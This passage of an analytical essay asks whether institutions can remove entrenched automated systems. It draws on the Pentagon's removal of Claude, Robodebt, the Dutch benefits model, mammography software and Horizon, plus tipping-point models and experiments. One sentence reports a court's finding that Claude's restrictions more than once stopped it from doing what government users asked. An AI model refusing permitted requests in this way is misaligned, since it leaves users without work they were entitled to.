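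Dixit's model predicts this sort of delay when a return seems likely. Hegseth had tried to rule out a return by calling his decision "final", but the District Court recorded that the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic just after the ban, saying "we are very close here". In September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). If the ban had looked more final, the removal might have finished sooner at no extra technical cost.

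### Forecasts and outcome

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that by 10 September it had moved "about 90%" of its classified work to other models, and that he expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products (cited in 정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

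| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hegseth, February: six months for the handover | A little over seven months |
| The Pentagon's AI chief, 17 March: more than a month just to start moving the work in Iran | The Pentagon had moved about 90% of all classified work by 10 September |
| Saunders, March: 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system | Other models were doing the classified work within about seven months |
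| Michael, 10 September: finished by the end of the month | Finished in early October |

The AI chief's forecast comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Saunders's forecast was the least accurate. He may have been describing replacing a whole system, while the Pentagon mostly changed the model inside systems it had already approved. The Pentagon may also have shortened its procedures because of the war or the deadline. It has not published the approvals, so an institution that can't waive its own rules shouldn't assume that seven months is enough.

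The removal finished about five weeks late, taking roughly a fifth longer than planned. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) notes that nobody has officially explained the delay. 정 attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude. Staff waiting for a settlement could also have caused it.

Michael's figures are weak evidence that no small group of systems was exceptionally hard to disentangle. If the figures are right, the first 90% took about 195 days and the last 10% about 25, so the last systems moved at close to the average pace. A few very hard cases should have made the end much slower. But "about 90%" was a spoken estimate from the official in charge, who didn't explain how he had counted.

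Michael's account of Maven is harder to check. He said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the same BBC report, says several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude until early October to sort satellite and drone images, including for operations against Iran. Maven does this kind of work. Both statements could still be true if the remaining 10% included image analysis outside Maven, or if Maven had a new model but some units kept using the old one. The BBC's sources were anonymous, and Michael had an interest in describing a smooth transition.

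Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, also said in October that the change had no operational impact, as Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. The staff who were working in Excel in March would probably have disagreed, at least about the first weeks.

### Was it harder to leave than to enter?

Removing Claude took less calendar time than adopting it. The security vetting of Anthropic alone took 18 months, more than twice as long as the whole removal. By the time of the ban, the agencies had been building on Claude for at least 14 months.

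This comparison makes the exit look too easy, though. The Pentagon's first AI supplier had to get a new kind of product through security and persuade people to use it. Its successors already had secure platforms, trained users and existing workflows to rebuild. Anthropic also made leaving easier than many suppliers would, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help remove Claude. And seven months of hurried work by many contractors at once may have cost more than the slower adoption did.

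Saunders called the cost of the removal "substantial", but nobody has published a figure. Calculating it would require knowing Palantir's bill for rebuilding Maven and who paid it, the hours staff spent, the cost of new security approvals, and the value of the work that was late or worse in the meantime. The Pentagon ordered its contractors to report how far they relied on Anthropic's products, and those reports would be a good place to start.

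Two published sums don't measure what it cost the Pentagon to remove Claude. The $200 million is the most the Pentagon could have spent under a two-year agreement, and gives little indication of what it cost to adopt Claude. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), but that loss isn't part of the Pentagon's exit cost.

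The case also doesn't show where the recovery threshold lies. The government issued an order instead of gradually making Claude less attractive until the military gave it up, and one official said staff complied because "no one wants to end their career over this". Much less pressure might have been enough. In court, the government's lawyer said the Pentagon had chosen the designation over a milder measure because it had to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Pentagon could simply have stopped doing business with the company. Since the Pentagon didn't try that first, nobody knows whether users would have given up Claude in response.

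### One AI system out, several in

The removal took seven months, which is strong evidence that a determined authority can remove an entrenched supplier, even in wartime and against the wishes of many users, but not that the military could return to human work. Michael said that the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model, and it now uses several, including OpenAI's and xAI's. This should make the next change of supplier easier, but it probably also makes the military more dependent on AI overall. One official told Vincent that their team can no longer bring in any product that hasn't gone through AI at least once.

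Whether the Pentagon had been locked in to Claude depends on whether the alternatives were better. In March, staff and contractors told Reuters that Anthropic's tools were better than the alternatives. Michael later said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Both accounts may be right, since the rival models had half a year to improve. If so, users had good reason to prefer Claude in March, and removing it became easier as its advantage shrank.

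Another official told Vincent that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which doesn't let users build agents or connect AI to their email, so the gap doesn't measure what the military lost by removing Claude.

The Pentagon was mainly worried that Claude might refuse requests in the future; it didn't remove Claude for having worked badly or hurt anyone. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" three days before the ban, and the District Court found that, apart from the dispute over restrictions, Anthropic had heard only positive feedback from its government customers about Claude's performance. The D.C. Circuit did note that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the one such incident that the District Court describes, the Centers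 for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem.

When an AI system does harm, someone first has to notice the harm, prove it and persuade whoever runs the system to act. The seven months don't include that stage, because from the first day the people at the top wanted Claude removed.

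## Have harmful automated systems been harder to remove than to install?

Unlike the Pentagon's leaders with Claude, the people in charge of a harmful system often want to keep it because they installed it. To remove it, someone has to decide to stop using it, and staff then have to carry out that decision. A long delay before the decision may be due to those responsible denying the fault, while a long delay afterwards suggests that the institution still depends on the system.

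The best-documented cases mostly involve software much simpler than current AI. They are useful because official inquiries have had time to establish who knew about the harm and when.

### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was a scheme for finding people who had received too much in welfare payments. Their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the scheme used annual earnings from the tax office and spread them evenly over the year. A student who earned $13,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned $500 every fortnight, and therefore to owe money. (All sums in this case are in Australian dollars.)

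Installing Robodebt took about two years. Staff at the Department of Human Services proposed it in June 2014, a manual version began in July 2015, and the online system followed in July 2016, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The first warnings came before either version started. In 2014, government lawyers advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department's analysis that year found that just over 95% of such debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. Officials then removed references to averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet.

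The royal commission concluded that it was apparent by the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. It found that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then, but the government kept using income averaging for almost three more years.

The government stopped the practice quickly once the responsible minister knew of an opinion on the scheme's legality. The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, gave the opinion on 24 September 2019. The minister learned of the opinion on 29 October, ordered an end to the practice on 8 November and announced the change on 19 November, three weeks after hearing about it. The rest of the scheme closed on 30 June 2020.

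The department had earlier suspended averaging, from February to August 2017, for people who had received a first letter but whose reviews were unfinished. The suspension covered only some cases, but it suggests that the department could have kept reviewing payments without averaging.

The department had not lost the people it needed, either. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary and agency workers to handle enquiries. This put it in a very different position from the hypothetical agency that let 60 caseworkers go.

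The government did depend on the scheme's savings, though. It had budgeted for $4.772 billion, and it could not reach that figure without averaging, which played a part in 52% to 66% of the debts between 2017 and 2020. Dropping the scheme would have left a gap in the published budget that a government that had never adopted it would not have faced. This is a form of dependence on history, even though nobody would have had to rebuild anything. The commission found that the focus on promised savings meant that stopping "was never an option".

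Denial explains more of the delay. In January 2017 the department's head told staff to stop working on a request for legal advice about averaging. Officials at the Department of Social Services withheld the 2014 advice from the ombudsman investigating the scheme. A consulting firm nearly finished a critical report, but the department never took delivery of it. When a woman challenged her debt in court in February 2019, the department recalculated it within days. The commission found that the government's strategy in the case was to avoid a ruling on averaging.

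The longer an official stays quiet about a problem, the harder it can be to speak up, because they also have to explain the delay. In 2018 a new head of the department, who had played no part in creating the scheme, asked the department's chief lawyer whether the scheme was lawful. The lawyer said it was. The commission noted that candid advice at that point would have raised the question of why the lawyer hadn't given it in 2017.

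People did not simply take the work back when averaging ended. The welfare agency still exchanges data with the tax office, but it can now also use wage data that employers report every payday, which removed much of the reason for averaging.

### What is left of the Robodebt bill without compensation

The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* gives most of the commonly quoted Robodebt figures. Their total suggests an enormous exit cost.

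| Item | Millions of Australian dollars |
|---|---|
| Debts refunded or written off | 1,700 |
| Interest paid to the people affected | 112 |
| Building, running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971 |
| **Total** | **2,783** |

The first two items are redress, which the exit cost excludes. When the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, it found that the government had collected about 751 million of the 1,700 million. The government withdrew its demands for the rest.

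Without redress, the bill falls by 65%, to 971 million. Even this is far more than the exit cost, because it includes setting the scheme up and running it for years. It may also include some redress, since the chapter on costs covers the class-action settlement and the inquiries, according to the abstract of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The exit cost is therefore an unknown, probably small, part of the 971 million. Ending the scheme also gave up no real saving, because the scheme saved only 406 million, or 9% of the planned amount, and so lost 565 million overall.

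Compensation can delay an exit even though it isn't part of the exit cost. Suppose an agency has wrongly taken 100 million from people. If it stops and says why, it has to repay everything. If it carries on, there is a 60% chance that a court will eventually make it repay. To an official who compares the expected repayments, admitting the error appears to cost 40 million more than carrying on, although the agency owes the full 100 million either way. If the agency takes another 50 million over the next year and the odds stay the same, the apparent extra cost rises to 60 million.

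This resembles phosphorus recycling in the lake, because the harm already done makes the harm less likely to stop. But the loop continues only while the officials expect to avoid repayment. If repayment were certain, waiting would gain them nothing and would increase the debt.

*What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, published by Money magazine, reports that more than half of those who received compensation got less than $300. The compensation a government agrees to pay can be far less than the harm done. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after they were pursued under the scheme.

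### The Dutch childcare benefits model

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to assign risk scores to applications for childcare benefits. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority dropped that factor in October 2018 and had stopped using the model by the end of 2020.

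The model did only part of the damage. Officials also treated all the clients of some childcare agencies as suspected fraudsters. When parents lacked documents for a small part of their costs, officials often demanded a whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing practice until October 2019. Removing the model earlier would have changed which parents officials picked out, but officials would still have treated those parents the same way.

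As in Australia, warnings came early. In March 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority wrote that it had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents. The national ombudsman published a critical report that August. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

The best-known figures for the affair are for redress. The government first set aside about half a billion euros, and by 2022 it expected to spend more than five billion on payments, cancelled debts and the large staff who assess parents' claims. These staff are repairing past decisions, and the authority would need them even if it still used the model. Their cost is therefore not an exit cost, though it is the item most easily mistaken for one, because hiring officials to do careful work by hand looks like a return to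 human work.

The Dutch total is almost all redress and includes no item for removing the model. Removal was probably cheap, because officials already examined the selected files themselves and needed only another way to select them. Adoption was probably cheap too, so the case doesn't show whether removing the model cost more than adopting it.

### Software for reading mammograms

Computer-aided detection marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for a radiologist to check. American regulators approved it in 1998. Three years later, radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised the amount it paid for the software on top of the mammogram fee. By 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screenings.

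Midway through this rise, a 2007 study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics found evidence of a problem. At the seven clinics that had introduced the software, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found per thousand screenings hardly changed.

A larger study in 2015 compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per thousand women either way. They caught 85.3% of the cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the 107 radiologists who worked both ways were significantly more likely to miss cancers when they used the software.

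Clinics kept the software despite the negative studies. Radiology Business reports a survey by John Keen and colleagues, who found it in 91.4% of digital mammography clinics in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. Keen and colleagues suggest that radiologists valued its help in finding tiny calcium deposits, and that some didn't know about the studies or didn't accept them. The software may also have helped find more early growths inside the milk ducts, though doctors disagree about whether finding those does more good than harm.

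Medicare was still paying extra for computer-aided detection (CAD) in 2016, so a clinic that dropped the software would have lost income. Because this pressure to use CAD hadn't fallen, its continued use isn't evidence of hysteresis, though it looks similar. *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (Fenton, 2015) called on Congress to end the payment. Medicare stopped paying for the software in 2018, by which time CAD was adding more than $400 million a year to health costs, according to Medical Xpress (2022).

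That sum, too, is what people paid to keep the software, not an exit cost. The ASCO Post gives a separate total of about $279 million for Medicare over several years, of which $163 million was extra fees and the rest went on further tests and treatment. Stopping would have saved most of this. Radiologists looked at every image themselves, so they could have returned to working without the software by switching it off. Of all the cases here, this one has perhaps the lowest exit cost for the work itself and one of the longest delays.

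The end of the payment could have tested for hysteresis. Use increased sharply when the payment rose in 2002, so a fall back to around 5% after 2018 would suggest no gap between the thresholds. But Keen's survey stops in 2016, and a later survey would be hard to interpret because better detection software, based on newer AI, has since come onto the market and would give clinics a new reason to use something similar.

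### Horizon, a comparison from ordinary software

Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, isn't AI, but it shows how an organization can depend on a system once the old way of working is gone. The Post Office began introducing it in branches in 1999, under a contract worth roughly £1 billion. Faults in the software created false shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office brought theft or fraud charges against hundreds of the people who ran those branches.

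The first part of the delay occurred because the Post Office denied that the system was faulty. The trade paper Computer Weekly published branch managers' complaints in 2009. In 2013 outside investigators reported faults, and a barrister warned the Post Office that an expert witness had failed to disclose known bugs. The Post Office still defended the system in court until it lost in December 2019.

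After that, few people could still deny the fault, but the Post Office kept using Horizon. Thousands of branches recorded every sale, pension payment and parcel through it and couldn't go back to paper accounts. The Post Office began building a replacement, which it hoped to finish by about 2025, but the estimated cost reportedly rose from £180 million to as much as £1.1 billion. In 2025 it was still running Horizon and looking for a different way to replace it. The later version of Horizon was also much more reliable, as the judge in the 2019 case accepted, so the Post Office had less reason to hurry.

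By 2025 the government had paid the victims more than £1 billion, which is close to the highest estimate for replacing the software. Only the replacement estimate is an exit cost, and it overstates the cost of leaving because it includes the cost of a modern system that the Post Office would have needed at some point anyway.

### Systems that went within days or weeks

In 2020 England cancelled its school exams because of the pandemic. Schools sent in the grades they thought each pupil would have achieved, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust them to fit each school's past results. When pupils received their A-level results on 13 August, almost 40% of the grades were lower than their teachers had proposed. Pupils protested, and on 17 August the government reverted to the teachers' grades, except where the algorithm's grade was higher.

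The algorithm had taken months to build and took four days to remove. The teachers' grades were already on file, so nobody had to grade the students again. The removal caused problems mainly for universities. The share of top grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and many universities had to find room for students they had just turned away.

The harm was also unusually hard to deny. Hundreds of thousands of pupils got their results on the same morning, and each could compare the algorithm's grade with what a teacher expected. A person who received a Robodebt letter had nothing similar to compare it with and might assume that the government was right. Redden and Grant's *Learning from cancelled systems* treats the exam algorithm as an example of how bias can enter such systems. The case shows at least as well how quickly a system can be withdrawn when everyone affected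 learns of the harm at the same time.

Companies have also reversed decisions quickly, though often only in part. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. Its union argued that calls were increasing, and in August the bank apologised and offered the staff their jobs back. In 2024 McDonald's ended a test of AI order-taking that had run for about three years at more than 100 American drive-throughs.

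In early 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said that cost-cutting had gone too far and lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. It kept the assistant for most enquiries, much as Ford kept its quality-control tools. These companies added people where AI worked badly, but their cases don't show that a company can remove AI from a whole line of work after relying on it for years.

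Figures on abandoned projects need the same care. In a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 companies by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% had abandoned most of their AI projects before putting them to use, up from 17% the year before. The average company had dropped 46% of its projects between the first trial and wide adoption. These companies stopped before staff, software and procedures had come to depend on the systems, so the survey measures how often companies decide not to adopt a system rather than how often they remove one they depend on. The consultancy Gartner's 2025 forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of projects using AI agents by the end of 2027 has the same limitation.

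### A survey of 61 cancelled systems

A wider search should depend less on which famous examples are chosen. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) searched published material and consulted experts to find automated systems that public bodies had cancelled or paused. They found 61 cases in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States.

Public bodies ended the systems in these 61 cases for several reasons, often in combination. Many had come to doubt that the system worked. Others acted after lawsuits, protests, press investigations or official reviews. Governments can therefore remove automated systems once they have them, and sometimes do so without a court forcing them to.

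The survey can't show how hard these systems are to remove, however, because it includes only those that public bodies cancelled or paused, and omits harmful systems still running because nobody can remove them. The 61 cancellations would mean that governments remove most of the systems they install if those countries had 100 comparable systems, but fewer than 1% if they had 10,000.

The list also misses systems that offices switched off before anyone wrote about them, which would make removal look rarer than it is. Redden and Grant counted "more than 50" cases in an earlier article, so the total grew as the search went on and may still be incomplete. A "pause" may also be temporary, as the partial suspension of Robodebt was in 2017.

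To learn how hard automated systems are to remove, researchers would need to list systems when public bodies install them and then follow all of them, including the unremarkable ones. They would need to record when someone first reported harm, when the body decided to stop using the system, and when staff last used it. The last date alone wouldn't show whether a system stayed in use for ten years because the body denied the harm or because it depended on the system.

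### Which features go with a hard exit?

The table separates the two delays as far as the dates allow.

| System | From a clear warning to a decision | From the decision to the end of use | Could people do the work without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt averaging | almost 3 years | about 3 weeks | yes |
| Dutch risk model | up to about 3 years | unclear | yes, they already checked the files |
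| Mammography software | 11 years until Medicare stopped paying | clinics may still use it | yes, they already read the images |
| Horizon | more than 10 years | unfinished in 2025 | no |
| English exam algorithm | 4 days | none | yes, the grades were on file |

For Robodebt, the three weeks start on the day the minister heard of the Solicitor-General's opinion, so they include both making the decision and carrying it out. For Horizon, the warning is the 2009 article and the decision is the start of work on a replacement after the 2019 judgment.

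How long a system has been in use is a poor guide to how hard it is to remove. The Australian department used averaging for more than four years and then gave it up within weeks, and radiologists could have stopped using their software at any time in twenty years. Horizon's age mattered because everything else in the branches had come to depend on it and they no longer had another way to keep the accounts. Whether people kept doing the task alongside the system seems to matter more.

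Payment rules can keep a system in use even when people can do the work without it. Leading journals published negative studies of mammography software, but clinics had a financial reason to keep using it, and many radiologists believed that it helped. Radiologists didn't need a regulator to train them to work without the software, because they could already read mammograms on their own.

The long delays in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain coincided with legal exposure. In all three, admitting the fault would have opened thousands of past decisions to challenge and forced people who had defended the system to explain themselves. The English government was also embarrassed in 2020, but it could correct every grade within days, before most of the harm was permanent. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of legal exposure from that of visibility, because the exam algorithm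 hurt everyone on the same day, while the other three systems hurt people one at a time.

Denial and dependence can also reinforce each other. While the Post Office insisted that Horizon was sound, it had little reason to prepare a replacement, so when it lost in court, it was no closer to being able to do without the system. An institution that denies a fault keeps signing contracts, retiring old procedures and training new staff on the faulty system.

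Dismissed staff matter most in the hypothetical agency's ledger, but these cases provide the least evidence about them, because none of the institutions had let its experts go, relied on a machine for years and then tried to do without it. Robodebt brought in extra workers. Dutch officials and American radiologists never stopped doing the work. The Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within weeks, and Klarna could recruit for a job that many people know how to do.

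## Does the analogy hold once people can foresee the trap and act together?

An institution should be able to escape a trap more easily than a lake can, because people have foresight and authority, while algae respond only to the conditions around them. The officials responsible for Robodebt and the managers responsible for Horizon had received written warnings about their systems, and people above them had the power to end both. But foresight can also give people reasons to wait, and they can use their authority to protect a system they chose.

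### How an institution differs from a lake

An office can prepare for a threshold before reaching it. Managers who suspect they may later want to drop an AI system can keep some assessors deciding claims by hand, or refuse a long contract. But anticipation can also speed up dependence, because an office that expects every other office to adopt AI may stop training assessors before it has bought a system itself.

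A government can order a jump from one state to the other, as the US government did when it told the Pentagon to drop Claude. A lake manager does something similar by removing the fish, but acts from outside the lake. A minister who could withdraw an AI system often answers for the department that runs it, counts on its savings, and hears about its faults from the people who chose it. According to *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, even laws that set off a change in social norms result from changing attitudes and growing social pressure. An order to remove a system may therefore come only after many people have turned against it.

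Rules can also move the thresholds. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, argue that a threshold usually depends on several conditions at once. Electric cars may take off with few charging points if petrol is expensive and subsidies are generous. Similarly, a regulator who can't make AI less attractive can still make it easier for an office to give up, for instance by requiring the office to keep its manual procedures current. Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026) applies the idea to society as a whole. It says that a society with stronger regulation and institutions would be able to absorb more AI before becoming unstable, but it gives no figures for these thresholds.

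Finally, people may find an option besides keeping the new system or returning to the old one. The lake in the model can only be clear or murky, but when the Australian welfare agency gave up income averaging, it did not have to rely only on its old methods, because employers had begun to report wages every payday. An office that wants to stop using a harmful AI system may likewise end up with better data, a simpler benefit rule or a different division of work between staff and software.

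### The old conditions may never return

AI systems keep getting better and cheaper, so the conditions under which an office first adopted one may never come back.

At a fee of 1 million a year, the hypothetical agency would adopt its system if errors cost less than 2.44 million a year and remove it if they cost more than 2.78 million. If the fee falls to 0.2 million, those thresholds rise to 3.24 and 3.58 million. Suppose errors cost 3 million a year. The agency would have removed the system at the old fee but keeps it at the new one. An agency that had never used AI would now buy the system too, so earlier adoption doesn't explain why the first agency keeps it. The lower fee raised the removal threshold by 0.8 million, more than twice the gap between the two thresholds.

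A regulator facing this agency has to outweigh an advantage that grows every year, which is a bigger problem than hysteresis. Hysteresis would matter more if the advantage fell sharply, for example because a vendor ended a discount or a court made users liable for errors. Researchers who want to measure a recovery threshold should watch for such events.

The speed of change can matter as well as its size. Abrams and colleagues describe "rate-induced tipping", in which a system that could have adapted to slow change leaves its original state because conditions change too fast. An office might manage to train its assessors as checkers if AI took over a tenth of its claims each year, but not if AI took over all of them in three months. A system that responds slowly can also pass a threshold briefly without tipping, much as Lambiotte's simulated workers returned to unaided work after a short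 enough boost.

### When can expectations override history?

In *History vs. Expectations* (1989, published in a journal in 1991), the economist Paul Krugman worked out when a group can leave a bad state simply because its members expect to leave it. In his model, workers choose between two industries, one of which becomes more productive as more people join it. The same equations can describe a profession, such as translation, whose members choose between using AI and working unaided.

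Krugman's question arises only if unaided work pays better when more colleagues do it. This is plausible for translators, because if many work unaided, clients allow time for it, agencies employ editors who can judge it, and universities keep teaching it.

Economists often assumed that workers gradually move toward whatever pays better today, as people do in the models of skill erosion. Krugman argued that if workers move only gradually, moving must be costly, so workers deciding whether to move will also consider future pay. Future pay depends on other workers' choices, so each worker has to guess what the others will do.

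In Krugman's model, adapted to the translators:

- x is the share of translators who work unaided.
- β(x − x*) is the yearly advantage of working unaided. It is negative when x is below the break-even share x*. A larger β means that translators' earnings depend more on one another's choices.
- q is the present value of being an unaided translator instead of an AI user, counting all future years.
- r is the yearly rate at which translators discount the future.
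- γ is the speed of adjustment.

Two equations connect them:

dx/dt = γq

dq/dt = rq − β(x − x*)

In the first equation, more translators switch to unaided work when its lifetime value, q, is higher. The second ties q to future earnings by requiring this year's advantage plus any rise in q to equal a return of r on q.

Expectations can override history only if

r² < 4βγ

When this holds, there is a range of starting values of x, which Krugman calls the overlap, where the outcome depends on expectations. The whole profession may end up working unaided if everyone expects that, or using AI if everyone expects that instead. Outside the overlap, the outcome depends on the starting value of x.

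Translators who discount the future heavily (a high r) don't care what colleagues will do in ten years. If β is small, colleagues' choices hardly affect a translator's pay. If γ is small, pay will stay near its present level for a long time whatever anyone expects, so translators follow present pay. Slow relearning would lower γ, which is how skill erosion makes history matter more even for people who plan ahead.

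The economists Kyoji Fukao and Roland Benabou corrected the end of Krugman's paths in 1993. In the model, moving costs more when many people move at once, so a worker could wait until everyone else had moved and then switch for free. The value q therefore has to fall to zero by the end of the move. This makes the overlap narrower but leaves Krugman's condition unchanged. With a break-even share of one half, solving the corrected equations gives an overlap that extends on either side of one half by

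½ exp(−π / √(4βγ/r² − 1))

This example assumes that the relative advantage of unaided work grows by half a year's pay as the share of the profession working unaided rises from 0% to 100% (β = 0.5). The columns show what share of the profession switches each year when switching is worth one year's pay.

| Discount rate | Overlap if 10% switch per year | Overlap if 1% switch per year |
|---|---|---|
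| 5% | 15% to 85% unaided | 35% to 65% unaided |
| 10% | 26% to 74% | 48% to 52% |
| 20% | 40% to 60% | none |
| 50% | none | none |

Even in the most favourable case, with 15% of translators unaided at the start, the whole profession takes about 14 years to return to working unaided. For the first six and a half years, unaided translators earn less than AI users. They have to keep believing throughout that the rest will follow.

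A profession in which everyone already uses AI is outside the overlap in every row. That result depends on the break-even share. If unaided work paid as well as AI once 30% of translators did it, then at a 5% discount rate and the faster speed, expectations alone could bring everyone back, even if no one were working unaided at the start. The break-even share rises as AI improves, and once it passes 100% there is no better state to return to.

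Foresight can also do damage. In the top left case, a profession with 80% of its members working unaided could move entirely to AI because they all expected it to. Confident forecasts of a profession's end could therefore help bring it about. Krugman also found stranger possibilities, including one in which nobody moves for now because everyone expects the others to start on some unknown date. He thought most of these "fairly silly", but the model allows them.

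Nobody seems to have measured β or γ for a real profession. The model is mainly useful for working out what a professional body could change. The body could raise γ by paying for retraining, or try to align expectations by announcing a date.

### What frees a group from a bad convention?

The workers in Krugman's model calculate perfectly. To see what real people do, researchers have let groups in the laboratory settle on a convention and then tried to shift it.

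In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two randomly paired members saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used the same alternative name.

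In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the others adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

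Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25% threshold to hold everywhere. In their model, the share of people needed to overturn a convention rises with the number of past encounters people remember, but it stays well below half even when they remember more than a hundred. This suggests that long habit alone doesn't make a convention permanent.

The confederates changed the group's choice of name without changing the conditions that had sustained it. But nobody in the experiment had a reason to prefer the old name, and the confederates didn't mind losing money. A quarter of the staff in a benefits office would find it harder to refuse an AI system that saves them hours a day. A committed quarter could just as well move an office toward AI.

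The critical share may also depend on how long researchers watch. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated committed minorities whose members move around a network in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*. In many set-ups the minority always won eventually, and its size mainly affected how long that took. This result again depends on the minority never giving up.

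In a more demanding experiment, reported in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) gave people a growing reason to abandon their convention. They put 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each period, students were paired and each chose blue or green. At first blue paid everyone more, so all the groups settled on it. Then students' payoffs changed, one by one and at random, so that green paid them more, until everyone would have been better off on green.

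Students who chose differently from their partner paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the group was on the partner's side. The first to leave blue therefore lost most. If b is the extra payment for one's preferred colour and p the maximum penalty, then switching pays, even for someone who doesn't expect to influence anyone, once the share of the group on green exceeds

½ − ½(b/p)

This tipping threshold falls from 43% to 30% as b rises from 14% to 40% of p. Andreoni and colleagues ran six groups in each of nine conditions.

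| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher benefit from changing | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about what other groups had come to prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
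| Reward for those who led the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The baseline is the most telling condition. The students knew from the instructions how preferences would change and at what rate, so they could foresee that blue would become the worse choice for everyone. All six groups stayed on blue anyway. A single poll in period 14, with the same payoffs, moved five groups out of six, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Foresight was not enough, but a public sign that the others also wanted to change usually was. (With six groups per condition, smaller differences, such as that between the poll and the information about other groups, mean little.)

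Students who could set the penalty made matters worse by raising it over time, especially after losing money in a mismatch. Something similar could happen at work if staff who have organised their day around AI-speed replies put pressure on a colleague who works unaided. Faster news didn't help much either. In most groups it led to fewer attempts to change, probably because would-be leaders quickly saw that nobody was following.

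Most of the students who started a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed on blue throughout, even where the change succeeded. They tended to be more willing to take risks and less inclined to conform. *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* finds, in a model, that people who always oppose the majority help a population leave a bad choice and also help it return if that choice becomes the best again.

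The blue groups were locked in, since everyone would have been better off on green. But preferences changed in only one direction, so the experiment doesn't measure a gap between two thresholds. Because the rules treat the colours alike, a group on green should get stuck in the same way if preferences changed back. Andreoni and colleagues mention in their column *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* that norms may lag behind attitudes in this way, and that such hysteresis could justify intervention.

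### Do social tipping points exist outside the laboratory?

Some researchers think their colleagues find tipping points too easily. *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (Milkoreit, Hodbod and Baggio, 2018) warned that using the term loosely hides possible differences between natural and social systems. *Social tipping points everywhere?* (Manjana Milkoreit, 2023) goes further, arguing that researchers overuse the idea and too often assume a tipping point instead of demonstrating one. Bloemink, who interviewed Milkoreit, wonders in *Social tipping points* (2025) whether hopes of sudden change for the better are wishful thinking. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) adds that the term conveys urgency but gives people little basis for acting.

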